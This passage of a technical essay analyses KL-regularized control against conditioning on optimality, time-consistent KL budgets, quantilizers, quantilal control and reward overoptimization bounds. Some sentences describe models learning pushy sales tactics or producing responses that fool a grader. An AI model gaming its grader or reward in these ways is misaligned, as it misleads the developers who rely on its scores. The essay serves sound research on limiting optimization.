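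High thresholds can also help. Russo simulated 100 options, one with reliable rewards averaging 0.9 and the rest with volatile rewards averaging 0.5. A moderately high threshold was better than the safe conversion at picking out the good option, but a very high one selected volatile options and lowered the average reward.

### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's fix keeps the posterior over trajectories, P*, as the target but restricts which distributions may approximate it. Each candidate must use the real transition probabilities, so only the policy can vary. We then choose the candidate P that minimizes D(P‖P*). The transition probabilities cancel from the log-ratio of P to P₀, as they did in the proof of the chain rule, leaving the KL-regularized objective J. Its solution uses the expected later value, as is correct for control.

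This repair does not match the posterior exactly. In the gamble example, ln Z is 7.01, while the best achievable J is 1.62. The difference of 5.39 nats is the divergence between the best policy's trajectory distribution and the posterior. No policy can remove it, because no policy can change the gamble's nine-in-ten chance of losing.

Approximation alone doesn't remove the optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes a common approximation in which the transitions remain free and still tilt toward high-value states.

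The direction of the divergence also matters. If we use the real transitions but minimize D(P*‖P) instead, we average over the posterior's trajectories, so the best policy imitates the actions in them and gambles 99.7% of the time. Generative distributional control minimizes a divergence in this direction. For a model writing alone, both directions have the same optimum if the model can represent the posterior exactly, but in a random environment they generally lead to different policies.

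Rawlik and colleagues repeat the repaired calculation, using each solution as the next base policy, and prove that the expected cost never rises. In our example, each round multiplies the odds of the safe option by e, whereas repeating the conditioning multiplies the odds of the gamble by 298 each time. According to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, repeating the repaired calculation converges to ordinary optimal control, while repeating the conditioning converges to risk-seeking control.

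In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey approach the issue by accounting for the order in which an agent receives information. They use *causally conditioned* probabilities, in which each action can depend on earlier events but not on later ones. An agent that must choose before the gamble's result is known therefore can't base its choice on having won.

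Tolpin treats the policy as the unknown, which removes the need for an optimality variable. Each deterministic policy gets a weight of exp(expected return). This averages over the environment's randomness before exponentiating. For our gamble, Tolpin's method also prefers the safe option by 2.7 to 1. It can differ from KL-regularized control when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice 90% of the time. Under Tolpin's posterior, the agent takes the reward with probability 73%. Under the soft Bellman recursion, with an even base policy and β = 1, it does so with probability 54% at each visit, because an agent that passes up the reward will probably get another chance.

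### Separate prices for policy and transitions

Control and conditioning are two settings of the problem that Bhole and colleagues pose in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, with one KL price, β, for changes to the policy and another, β_d, for changes to the transitions. In terms of rewards, their recursion keeps the usual formula for V and replaces the one for Q with

Q(h,a) = r(h,a) + β_d ln E[exp(V(h′)/β_d)].

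With β = 1, the gamble example gives:

| Transition price β_d | Value of the gamble | Preference | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.00 | Safe, 2.7 to 1 | KL-regularized control |
| 10 | 1.59 | Safe, 1.5 to 1 | Mildly optimistic control |
| 1 | 7.70 | Gamble, 298 to 1 | Conditioning on optimality |
| Just above 0 | 10.00 | Gamble, 2,981 to 1 | Best case assumed |
| −1 | 0.11 | Safe, 6.7 to 1 | Pessimistic control |

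An infinite weight on the KL term for the transitions keeps them fixed. When the policy and transition terms have equal weights, the objective penalizes the KL divergence of the whole trajectory distribution, and the solution is exactly the posterior. Equal weights also make the Bellman equation linear, so the computational advantages of linearly solvable control come with optimism about anything the controller can't influence. In the example, the preference switches from the safe option to the gamble when β_d falls below about 6.6.

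A negative coefficient on the KL term for transitions reverses the direction of the optimization over them. The transitions then shift toward bad outcomes, and the KL term limits how far they shift. An engineer might choose this setting to guard against an inaccurate model of the environment.

Without the policy penalty, the problem reduces to ordinary optimal control if the transitions are fixed and to *risk-sensitive control* if they are adjustable. Risk-sensitive control seeks or avoids risk depending on the sign of β_d.

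If the real transitions are deterministic, the value of β_d makes no difference, because each action has only one possible next state and moving probability to any other would make the KL divergence infinite.

### Tools, users and noisy graders

When a language model writes alone, its transitions are deterministic, so control and conditioning agree if each response has a fixed score. If graders disagree, or a sampled language model does the grading, the score is random. Control then compares responses by their average scores, while conditioning on individual scores favors responses that occasionally score very high. Tolpin's two-action example has this kind of randomness, which affects only the reward.

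A model that calls tools or talks with a user also faces random transitions. Imagine a sales assistant that can make a modest offer worth 2 or a pushy one that brings in 10 from one customer in ten. This is the same gamble, with the customers' replies supplying the luck, and the result of training depends on the method:

- Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the assistant's own tokens averages the reward over real replies. Its optimum is the control policy, which prefers the modest offer.
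- Imitating sampled conversations with weights of exp(R/β) leads to the conditioned policy, which nearly always makes the pushy offer. Imitating only the highest-scoring conversations can have a similar effect.
- Estimating a soft value by averaging exp(R/β) over the base model's continuations, which is correct for text written alone, now gives the conditioning value. At the start of the sales conversation it is 7.01, while the control value is 1.62.

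A developer could estimate the control value in this one-step case by testing each offer on several customers and averaging each offer's rewards before exponentiating. In a longer conversation, the developer has to alternate between averaging over the customer's replies and taking the soft value over the assistant's choices, so one average over complete conversations isn't enough.

Yes-or-no success avoids the bias toward large, unlikely rewards, but imitation can still suffer from a mismatch between training and use. Russo points out that successful trajectories contain lucky draws from the environment, which a policy can't reproduce by copying the actions. Suppose a search tool finds the right page in one run out of ten, and nearly all successful runs come from those cases. The training examples mostly show what to do with the right page, but in use the agent has the wrong page nine times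 in ten. Russo's bound on the change in success rate due to imperfect imitation grows with the square root of this mismatch, so a tenfold mismatch makes the bound about 3.2 times as large. When a model only writes text, with no environment responding, successful trajectories and those of an exact imitator visit the same states equally often, so the bound doesn't include this extra factor.

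## A penalty, a total budget or a cap at every step

An agent on a long task usually replans as it reads tool outputs and user replies. A plan is *time-consistent* if it is still optimal whenever the agent replans. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) relates this property to Bellman's principle of optimality. Plans made under a constant penalty per nat of KL are time-consistent. Plans made under a total KL budget are time-consistent only if the agent correctly tracks the KL budget left for the remaining steps. A cap at every step is easy to follow but usually yields less reward.

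### Replanning under a constant penalty

Suppose an agent has reached history h and plans again with the same reward, base policy and β. Let J(h) be the expected reward minus β times the KL from h onward. The agent's original objective is the sum of three parts: the reward and KL from before h, the contribution of trajectories that never pass through h, and J(h) times the probability of reaching h. The agent's choices after h affect only J(h).

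The soft Bellman recursion maximizes J(h). At h and at every later history, Q and V depend only on future rewards and KL, so solving the recursion again from h gives the same Q, V and action probabilities. The plan therefore stays optimal after every history, however unlikely.

The agent doesn't need to know how many nats it has already used, since the penalty for the next one is β whether it has used 5 or 50. In the two-letter example with β = 1, an agent that has written B and replans will write a second B with probability 5/6, as it first planned. But β doesn't limit the total, which grows if the rewards do.

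### Dividing a total budget among branches

Now suppose that the total KL may not exceed K. Let π* be the best policy for a penalty β, with β chosen so that π* uses exactly K nats. Since π* maximizes the penalized objective, any other policy π satisfies

E_π[R] − β · D(π‖π₀) ≤ E_π*[R] − β · K.

Any policy π within the budget has D(π‖π₀) ≤ K, so E_π[R] ≤ E_π*[R]. The best policy for the penalty is therefore also best for the matching budget. In the two-letter example, a budget of 0.313 nats matches β = 1. As β falls from infinity to zero, the total KL rises continuously from 0 to 1.386 nats, so every budget in between has its own β.

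The difference between a penalty and a budget appears when the agent replans. The first letter uses 0.131 nats of the 0.313-nat budget. The remaining 0.182 is an average over two branches. The plan allots 0.243 nats to the branch that starts with B, which occurs three-quarters of the time, and none to the branch that starts with A, where no reward is possible. An agent that has written B and continues as planned will use 0.373 nats in total. The plan still meets the budget on average, because runs that start with A use only 0.131 nats.

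The agent could easily get this wrong in two ways. It might reset its budget to 0.313 nats after the first letter, but it would then write a second B 87.3% of the time instead of 83.3% and exceed the total budget. Or it might allow itself the average remainder, 0.182 nats, after either letter, which is too little after B and has no use after A.

| Limit | Probability of BB | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
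| Penalty with β = 1 | 0.625 | 0.313 |
| Budget of 0.313, separate allowance for each branch | 0.625 | 0.313 |
| Budget of 0.313, renewed after the first letter | 0.655 | 0.365 |
| Budget of 0.313, average remainder in both branches | 0.594 | 0.267 |
| Cap of 0.156 at each letter | 0.596 | 0.277 |

In each row, the agent follows the base policy after an A.

Renewing the budget before every decision lets the agent exceed it by more on longer tasks. Take 1,000 identical, independent decisions and a total budget of 10 nats, which the agent should spread evenly at 0.01 nats per decision. If the budget instead resets to 10 nats before every decision, and the agent plans to spread it evenly over the decisions that remain, it uses 10/1,000 nats on the first, 10/999 on the second, and finally 10/1 on the last. Each plan stays within the 10-nat limit, but the total used is about 75 nats, provided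 the last few decisions allow such large divergences.

To stay consistent, the agent must track an allowance K(h) for its current branch and keep the KL of the next step plus the average of the later allowances K(h′) at or below K(h). Under the best division of the budget, an extra nat of KL adds the same amount of reward in every branch. This amount is β, so it is simpler for the agent to store β than a separate allowance for every possible history.

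### Equal caps

A developer could instead divide the budget equally between the steps. Each letter then gets half of 0.313 nats, or 0.156, which lets the agent raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.772. It therefore writes BB with probability 0.772² = 0.596, compared with 0.625 when both letters share the same total budget.

Most of this loss comes from unused nats. After an A, the agent has an allowance of 0.156 but nothing to gain from using it, so its actual total is only 0.277. With a pooled budget of 0.277, it would reach BB with probability 0.602. The rest of the loss, from 0.602 to 0.596, comes from dividing the nats evenly when giving more to the second letter would have been better.

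The loss can be far greater when one step matters more than the rest. Suppose the reward depends only on the opening word from our earlier example, which the base model uses in 1% of responses. With a total budget of 4.6 nats, the model can use it every time. Spreading the same budget evenly over 460 tokens limits the word's probability to about 2.7%.

Caps have two advantages. They need no memory, since the limit at each history doesn't depend on how the agent got there. They also hold in every branch, while a pooled budget limits only the average over branches. A developer worried about what the model will do after a particular rare prompt or tool result may reasonably accept a lower reward to have the limit hold there.

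### Discounting and changing penalties

An objective that discounts later steps penalizes a discounted sum of the per-step KL terms rather than the total KL. Brown and colleagues allow a discount factor γ in their general objective but set it to 1 for language models.

A discounted agent still keeps to its plan, because its recursion looks the same from every history, but the plan is not the best one for any total budget. In the two-letter example with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the first letter's Q for B falls from ln 3 to half of ln 3. The agent writes B first 63.4% of the time and BB 52.8% of the time, with a total KL of 0.190 nats. The best policy with a total budget of 0.190 nats would write BB 53.9% of the time. The mismatch is also visible without computing any KL, since AA has probability 0.183 and BA has 0.106. Both earn nothing and were equally likely under the base policy, so tilting would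 have kept them equal.

On long tasks, the discounted KL can stay small while the total KL grows large. With γ = 0.99, a policy that diverges by 0.01 nats at every step has a discounted KL of at most 1 nat, however long it runs. Its total KL is 10 nats after 1,000 steps and 1,000 nats after 100,000.

Changing β during an episode has two possible effects, depending on how the agent applies the change. Suppose β is 1 at the first letter and 0.5 at the second. If the agent knows this schedule from the start and charges each letter at its own rate, the recursion still works with the appropriate β in each line, and replanning changes nothing. But nats at different steps now have different prices, so the objective no longer depends on their total. AA has probability 0.109 and BA 0.030, which again no tilted distribution could produce. (Coefficients that differ between tokens have the same effect.)

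Alternatively, the agent might apply its current β to the whole future. At the start it uses β = 1 and plans to follow a B with another B five times in six. By the time it makes that second choice, β has become 0.5, and it chooses B 25 times in 26. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, prove a general version of this result for a quantity with the same formula as the soft value. If the coefficient follows a fixed schedule, valuing the future in stages, using the current coefficient at each stage, agrees with valuing it all at once only when the coefficient never changes. The staged value is at least as high as the single valuation when β falls over time, and at most as high when β rises. Here β falls, and the staged value is 0.834, while a single valuation with β = 1 gives 0.693.

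Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β between training updates to keep a language model near a target KL. It kept β constant within each response, so it created neither problem.

### The entropic uniqueness theorem

Acciaio and Penner's subject is finance, where a *risk measure* turns a random loss L into the amount of capital a bank should hold against it. The *entropic* risk measure is

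(1/γ) · ln E[exp(γL)],

where γ is now the bank's aversion to risk rather than a discount factor. With reward in place of loss and 1/β in place of γ, this is the soft value of a model that writes alone. Like the soft value, it is the result of a maximization, here of the expected loss under an alternative probability model minus 1/γ times that model's KL divergence from the bank's own. The bank imagines probabilities shifting toward losses, and our agent shifts them toward rewards.

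A *dynamic* risk measure gives such a number at every time, based on what the bank knows by then. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic measure with a constant γ is the only one with a short list of properties. In terms of losses, the conditions are:

- A loss of zero has zero risk, adding a known amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk, and a larger loss never has a smaller risk.
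- The measure is *law-invariant*. At the start, the risk depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss.
- The measure is *time-consistent*. Replacing the final loss by its risk as assessed at some later time leaves today's risk unchanged.
- The measure is *relevant*. Any possible loss, however small or unlikely, has a positive risk if there is no chance of a gain.
- New, continuously distributed randomness arrives at every step.

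If the measure is also *convex*, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two positions never exceeds the weighted average of their risks, then γ lies between zero and infinity. Without convexity, γ can also be negative. At γ = 0 the measure is the expected loss, which corresponds to an infinite β, and at γ = ∞ it is the worst possible loss, which corresponds to β = 0. A convex, law-invariant measure automatically satisfies the relevance condition.

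The proof begins with a fair coin toss for a small stake. For some value of γ, the entropic measure assigns this bet the same risk as the unknown measure does. Kupper and Schachermayer then add a fixed payment to each toss so that its risk is zero, and combine many tosses into a random walk. By time consistency, the bank can stop the walk by any rule with a deadline and its risk will still depend only on the starting point. With small enough stakes, a suitable stopping rule can approximate almost any distribution of losses. By law invariance, risk depends only on that distribution, so the two measures must agree on every loss.

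*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough for the theorem, whereas the original proof used infinitely many.

We can use the theorem to show that the trouble with renewed budgets isn't limited to the two-letter example. We define the value of a random reward as the highest expected reward a policy can attain within K nats of the base policy. This value is law-invariant and convex, and it meets the first condition on the list. Doubling every reward doubles the value, since the best policy within a fixed budget doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Among the entropic measures, only the two limits, the plain average and the maximum, double in this way. A positive, finite budget gives neither, so no set of later valuation rules can make the value time-consistent.

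This is consistent with the earlier success of separate branch allowances, because those allowances depended on the reward. If the reward were for AA instead of BB, the agent would need 0.243 nats after an A and none after a B. The theorem rules out a fixed rule that works for every reward, but not an allocation that the agent computes for one reward and then remembers.

Law invariance is the condition most open to doubt. Beiglböck and colleagues point out that a law-invariant measure can't depend on when the bank learns the outcome. Under the schedule with β = 1 and then 0.5, a reward of ln 5 that the base policy earns half the time is worth 1.099 if the first letter decides it and 1.282 if the second does, although its distribution is the same. If a measure may depend on this timing, many more measures are time-consistent. Under a mild continuity condition, we can build one by applying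 any law-invariant measure to the last step, another to the step before, and so on back to the start.

KL-regularized control in a random environment belongs to this wider class because the value of a gamble depends on whether the environment or the agent's own sampling decides the outcome. The control policy is time-consistent, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem's setting is closer to that of a language model writing alone, though a real model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so its randomness isn't continuous. I therefore read the theorem as a reason to prefer a constant β in a rule meant for all rewards and base policies.

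### Quantilizers

A KL budget limits an average of log-ratios. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* instead limits the ratio itself for every outcome, by sampling from the best fraction q of the base policy's options, ranked by estimated utility. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the base policy imitates human traders, it will rarely make trades that cause a crash, and the quantilizer can make such trades only moderately more common.

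The guarantee follows from the definition. The quantilizer discards some options and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times likelier. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

Σ π(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(x) · c(x).

An agent that samples from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most ten times the base policy's, and one that samples from the top 1% at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

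*Quantilizing* also maximizes expected utility under a density-ratio cap of 1/q. The agent should raise the probability of the best option to the cap, then the next best, until it has no probability left to assign. Any policy with a higher maximum ratio has a weaker guarantee, since the entire cost might fall on the option whose probability rose most. *When to use quantilization* notes that this is also a problem for an agent that adds a bonus for an action's base probability to its utility and then always takes the highest-scoring action. If the base policy took that action once in a million times, the agent's expected cost could be a million times the base policy's.

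In the two-letter example, a quantilizer over whole strings with q = 0.4 gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1. The top 40% of the base probability consists of the 25% on BB and another 15% from the other three strings, which tie. If the agent divides the tie evenly, BB gets 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and each of the others gets 0.125. The policies match because there are only two levels of reward. With more levels, a KL penalty would increase a string's probability relative to the base smoothly with its reward, while a quantilizer would scale the probability of every string above its threshold by the same factor.

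### One quantilizer or many

The bound of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses among whole trajectories, the bound covers any cost a trajectory may have. If the agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the probability ratios multiply, and a trajectory can become (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base policy.

Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent makes a particular mistake at each of five steps, and the base policy makes each mistake independently 1% of the time, so its chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁰. If the utility function scores these mistakes highly, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 makes each one up to 10% of the time, and its chance of disaster can rise to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 100,000. Quantilizing whole trajectories with the same q would give a chance of at most 10⁻⁹. To guarantee that the chance of disaster rises by at most a factor of ten over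 1,000 steps, an agent that quantilizes every step can discard only 0.23% of the base policy's probability at each one.

Suppose costs add up over steps, each depends only on that step's action, and the base policy's expected cost at a step is the same whatever happened before. Quantilizing each step then multiplies the expected total cost by at most 1/q, rather than by an exponential factor. The exponential factor is a danger when harm requires a combination of unusual actions. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

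The logarithms of the caps add over steps, as KL divergences do, so a cap of 1/q at each of T steps gives T · ln(1/q) for the trajectory. This sum bounds the log-ratio of every trajectory, whereas the total KL is the average log-ratio. For the quantilizer in the two-letter example, the average is 0.313 nats and the maximum is ln 2.5, or 0.916 nats. A cap of M also limits the KL to ln M, but a KL budget of ln M allows some outcomes to become much more than M times as likely, as long as they remain rare enough.

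Dividing a cap equally between steps can also work where dividing a KL budget does not. A cap of 2.5 on whole strings splits into two caps of √2.5 ≈ 1.58, which let the agent write B with probability 0.791 each time and BB with probability 0.625, the same as under the undivided cap. The total KL is slightly higher, at 0.322 nats. Each string has its own product of ratios, so the unused allowance after an A doesn't reduce what is available after a B. Equal caps would still do badly if the reward depended on the first letter alone.

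Replanning causes the same problem as before. An agent with a cap of 2.5 that writes its first B with probability 3/4 has used a ratio of 1.5, which leaves 2.5/1.5 ≈ 1.67. If it resets the cap to 2.5 instead, it always writes a second B, and BB becomes three times as likely as under the base policy, which exceeds the original cap. In finance, the best value attainable under a density-ratio cap is called *Average Value at Risk*, with losses in place of utility. Acciaio and Penner report that it isn't time-consistent and that, under a continuity condition, no choice of later convex risk measures can make it so. The standard remedy is to apply the measure recursively. This restores consistency but replaces the cap on the whole sequence with a cap at every step, so the bounds multiply across steps.

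### What the cost bound assumes

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the kind of error in its utility function. *When to use quantilization* treats an action's true value as the explicit utility plus a hidden term. If the hidden term is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy, quantilizing with fraction q guarantees an expected true value of at least the expected explicit utility minus k/q. With k = 1, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from 2 to 10, so it improves the guarantee only if expected explicit utility rises by more than 8. If explicit utility is nearly flat, the best choice may be q = 1, which imitates the base policy.

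If hidden losses can't exceed some known amount, the agent might as well maximize utility or imitate the base policy, depending on the numbers. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. The base policy's harms may be tolerable only because some of its other actions do enormous good, and a quantilizer could discard those actions. *When to use quantilization* argues that the unlimited case is the right model for a fully autonomous agent with a general task, since its actions can have far-reaching good and bad effects. I find that persuasive, and it limits quantilizers to narrower tasks in which a modest improvement over the base policy is enough.

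### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). The designer assumes only that the base policy's expected discounted penalty is at most 1. The designer also chooses a number η, and the *quantilal* policy maximizes expected reward minus η times the penalty, for the worst penalty that meets this condition.

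The worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor. Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the base policy's share. The agent then maximizes

E_π[R] − η · max_s ( Z_π(s) / Z₀(s) ).

This penalizes the largest ratio between the time the agent spends in a state and the time the base policy spends there, instead of the largest ratio between their trajectory probabilities. For example, in 1,000 independent draws where the state records only the latest draw, quantilizing every draw with q = 0.1 can make a trajectory 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier, but the agent spends at most ten times as long in any state as the base policy does. If a state can be reached only by a series of unusual actions, the ratio of times can still grow exponentially with the length of the series.

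As with ordinary optimal policies, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. With geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it can depend on the state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. It also depends on where the episode starts, because a state that is rarely reached from the start may be often reached from the agent's current position. An agent that recomputes its policy midway, with a new worst-case penalty, may therefore switch to a different policy, so it should compute the policy once and keep it.

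Kosoy's first algorithm calculated the best guaranteed value by linear programming, a fast method for maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. It then found the action probabilities by binary search to any desired accuracy. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that an exact solution also takes only polynomial time when the discounting is geometric and all inputs are rational numbers. To see why linear programming applies, let φ(s,a) be the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let M be the largest allowed ratio. We maximize

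Σ φ(s,a) · R(s) − η · M

subject to Σₐ φ(s,a) ≤ M · Z₀(s) for every state, together with linear equations that make the time spent in each state match the arrivals from other states. Dividing φ(s,a) by the total time in s gives the probability of action a.

Quantilal control's advantage over quantilizing trajectories depends on what the state records. A robot may return to the same position by many routes, and the penalty for being there is the same each time. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so it can reach each finished response in only one way. The ratio of the times the two models spend in that final state is then the ratio of the probabilities they give the response, so quantilal control has to limit the same ratio as a quantilizer over whole responses.

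## How much optimization a total KL budget allows

To predict what a model trained with a penalty β or a budget of K nats might do, a developer also needs to know the size of the reward, when it arrives, and how often the base policy already behaves that way.

### The ceiling at the optimum

Let π* be the best policy for a penalty β, and let K* be its total KL. The base policy has zero divergence from itself, so its score is just its expected reward, E₀[R]. The best policy scores at least as much:

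E*[R] − β · K* ≥ E₀[R], and therefore K* ≤ (E*[R] − E₀[R])/β.

In the two-letter example with β = 1, the expected reward rises from 0.402 to 1.006, so the total KL can be at most 0.604 nats. The actual total is 0.313 nats. The difference of 0.291 is the base policy's loss, β · D(π₀‖π*). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula, with discounting, to measure how much a task's soft value can exceed the base policy's value.

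The inequality holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the base policy on the KL-regularized objective, so it gives a quick check on a training run. Suppose a run with β = 0.05 raises the average reward from 0.3 to 0.7. The ceiling is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.05 = 8 nats. If the measured total is 12 nats, the new policy scores 0.7 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.1, which is below the base policy's 0.3.

If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end, the gain can't exceed 1, so K* is at most 1/β. With β = 0.1, this limit is 10 nats, whether the response has 100 tokens or 100,000. If the reward can be as high as 1 at each of T steps, the limit rises to T/β. For example, suppose the base policy is a fair coin, each heads gives a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. The optimal coin lands heads 88.1% of the time and diverges from the base by 0.328 nats per toss. Over 1,000 tosses, the total divergence is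 328 nats, which is below the 762 nats obtained by dividing the actual gain in expected reward by β.

A small β makes the ceiling on total KL very high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 when the divergence from the base model keeps climbing. If a coefficient of 0.001 multiplies the total KL of a response and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 1,000 nats.

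### A threshold in the penalty

The simplest reward is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out this case exactly. Let p be the event's probability under the base policy. Tilting multiplies the weight of every successful response by w = exp(1/β) and leaves the failures alone, so after normalizing, the event has probability

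p · w / (1 − p + p · w).

For an event that the base policy produces once in a million responses, the optimum changes abruptly with β:

| β | Probability of the event | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.06 | 95% | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the total KL about seventyfold. The new odds are the base odds multiplied by exp(1/β), so raising 1/β from 10 to 20 multiplies them by another 22,026. The event stays rare while its odds are far below 1, and there is almost no probability left to gain once they are far above 1. Most of the rise in probability therefore happens around even odds, which occur here at 1/β = ln((1 − p)/p) = 13.8, or β = 0.072.

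Raising the event's probability from 10% to 90% requires increasing 1/β by 4.4, whatever p is. For a one-in-a-million event, this means lowering β from 0.086 to 0.062, and for a one-in-a-trillion event, from 0.039 to 0.034. The increase in probability therefore happens over a narrower range of β for rarer events.

A developer can easily miss the event's switch from rare to common. A developer who samples 50 responses at β = 0.1 has about a one in three chance of never seeing the event, but at β = 0.05 it occurs in nearly every response. A sudden rise in correct proofs would be convenient, but the same rise in responses that fool the grader would be dangerous.

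Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and deriving β from it. A 90% target requires β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The developer first has to estimate the base model's success rate, p. A batch of samples is enough if p is 10%, but the developer would need millions if p is one in a million.

### Rare events under a fixed budget

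A budget limits the probability of any event, whatever the reward and however long the trajectory. Let the event have probability p under the base policy and μ under the new one. If we record only whether the event happened, this grouping can't raise the KL divergence, so

K ≥ μ ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

We can split the right side into μ ln(1/p), plus a second term (1 − μ) ln(1/(1 − p)) that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability μ. That entropy is at most ln 2. Dropping the second term and rearranging gives

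μ ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The denominator is a logarithm, so making an event a thousand times rarer under the base policy lowers this limit only modestly. A density-ratio cap, the kind of limit that quantilizers obey, is much stricter. The table compares a budget of ten nats with a cap of e¹⁰, or 22,026:

| Base probability | Limit with a 10-nat budget | Limit with a cap of e¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Always | Always |
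| 1 in a million | 77% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 2 in 100 million |

A policy can come very close to the 52%. Suppose it makes the event happen in half of its trajectories, about 500 million times the base rate, and otherwise behaves as the base policy would. The log-ratio is about 20 nats in the first half and near zero in the second, so the average is about 10 nats. For small budgets the simple formula gives too loose a bound, and it's better to solve the first inequality directly. With 0.01 nats and a one-in-a-million event, the formula gives 5%, while the true limit is 0.16%.

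Raising an output's probability from q to α, where α is small but far above q, uses about α ln(α/q) nats of KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to token strings found by searching for high scores from a reward model. The highest-scoring string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Producing it in 1% of responses would use 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

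That reward model gave no enormous scores. When enormous scores are possible, a KL budget may not limit the average reward. Suppose the base policy gets a reward of at least t with probability 1/t³. A reward of 1,000 or more then has probability one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward and uses 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward of a million or more to 1 in 100,000 also adds more than 10, but uses only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any *heavy-tailed* reward, meaning one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, the average reward can be as high as we like while the KL divergence is as close to zero as we like. This can't happen with a bounded reward, and the reward models they sampled appeared to have light tails.

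### How much reward a nat can add

For a reward that follows a normal distribution under the base policy, with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average reward has a simple formula. No policy's score exceeds the soft value, which for a normal reward is the mean plus σ²/(2β). Any policy with a total KL of K therefore gains at most

β · K + σ²/(2β)

for every β, and the bound is lowest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). Ten nats allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes 40 nats.

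In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove this bound for a model in which the developer learns about the true reward only by comparing pairs of responses. If the developer has M comparisons, and a fraction f of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt, K in the formula becomes the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2fM). With 300,000 comparisons and f = 1/1,000, ln(1 + 2fM) is 6.4 nats, so a budget larger than that would let the policy diverge further without raising the limit on its true reward.

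The model is very simplified, since it treats the rewards of different responses as independent. Even so, its predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them.

### Nats as best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling gives a more concrete sense of these quantities. A program draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rank all possible responses by reward, on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a base sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n samples has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of the log of this density is

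ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the base policy of 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports experiments up to n = 60,000. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so matching 20 nats takes 1.3 billion samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the model is a fair coin and heads is rewarded, best-of-60,000 returns heads practically every time. Its KL divergence from the coin is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but the formula gives about 10. The formula overestimates here because the samples repeat the same two outcomes. If no response has probability above δ and all rewards differ, the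 formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This is negligible at any practical n for 100-token responses with probabilities near 10⁻³⁰, but the error can be large when the model gives one-word answers.

In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement in win rate comes at low KL. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected response beats a base response at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This bound is 91% for n = 10, at 1.4 nats, and 99% for n = 100, at 3.6 nats.

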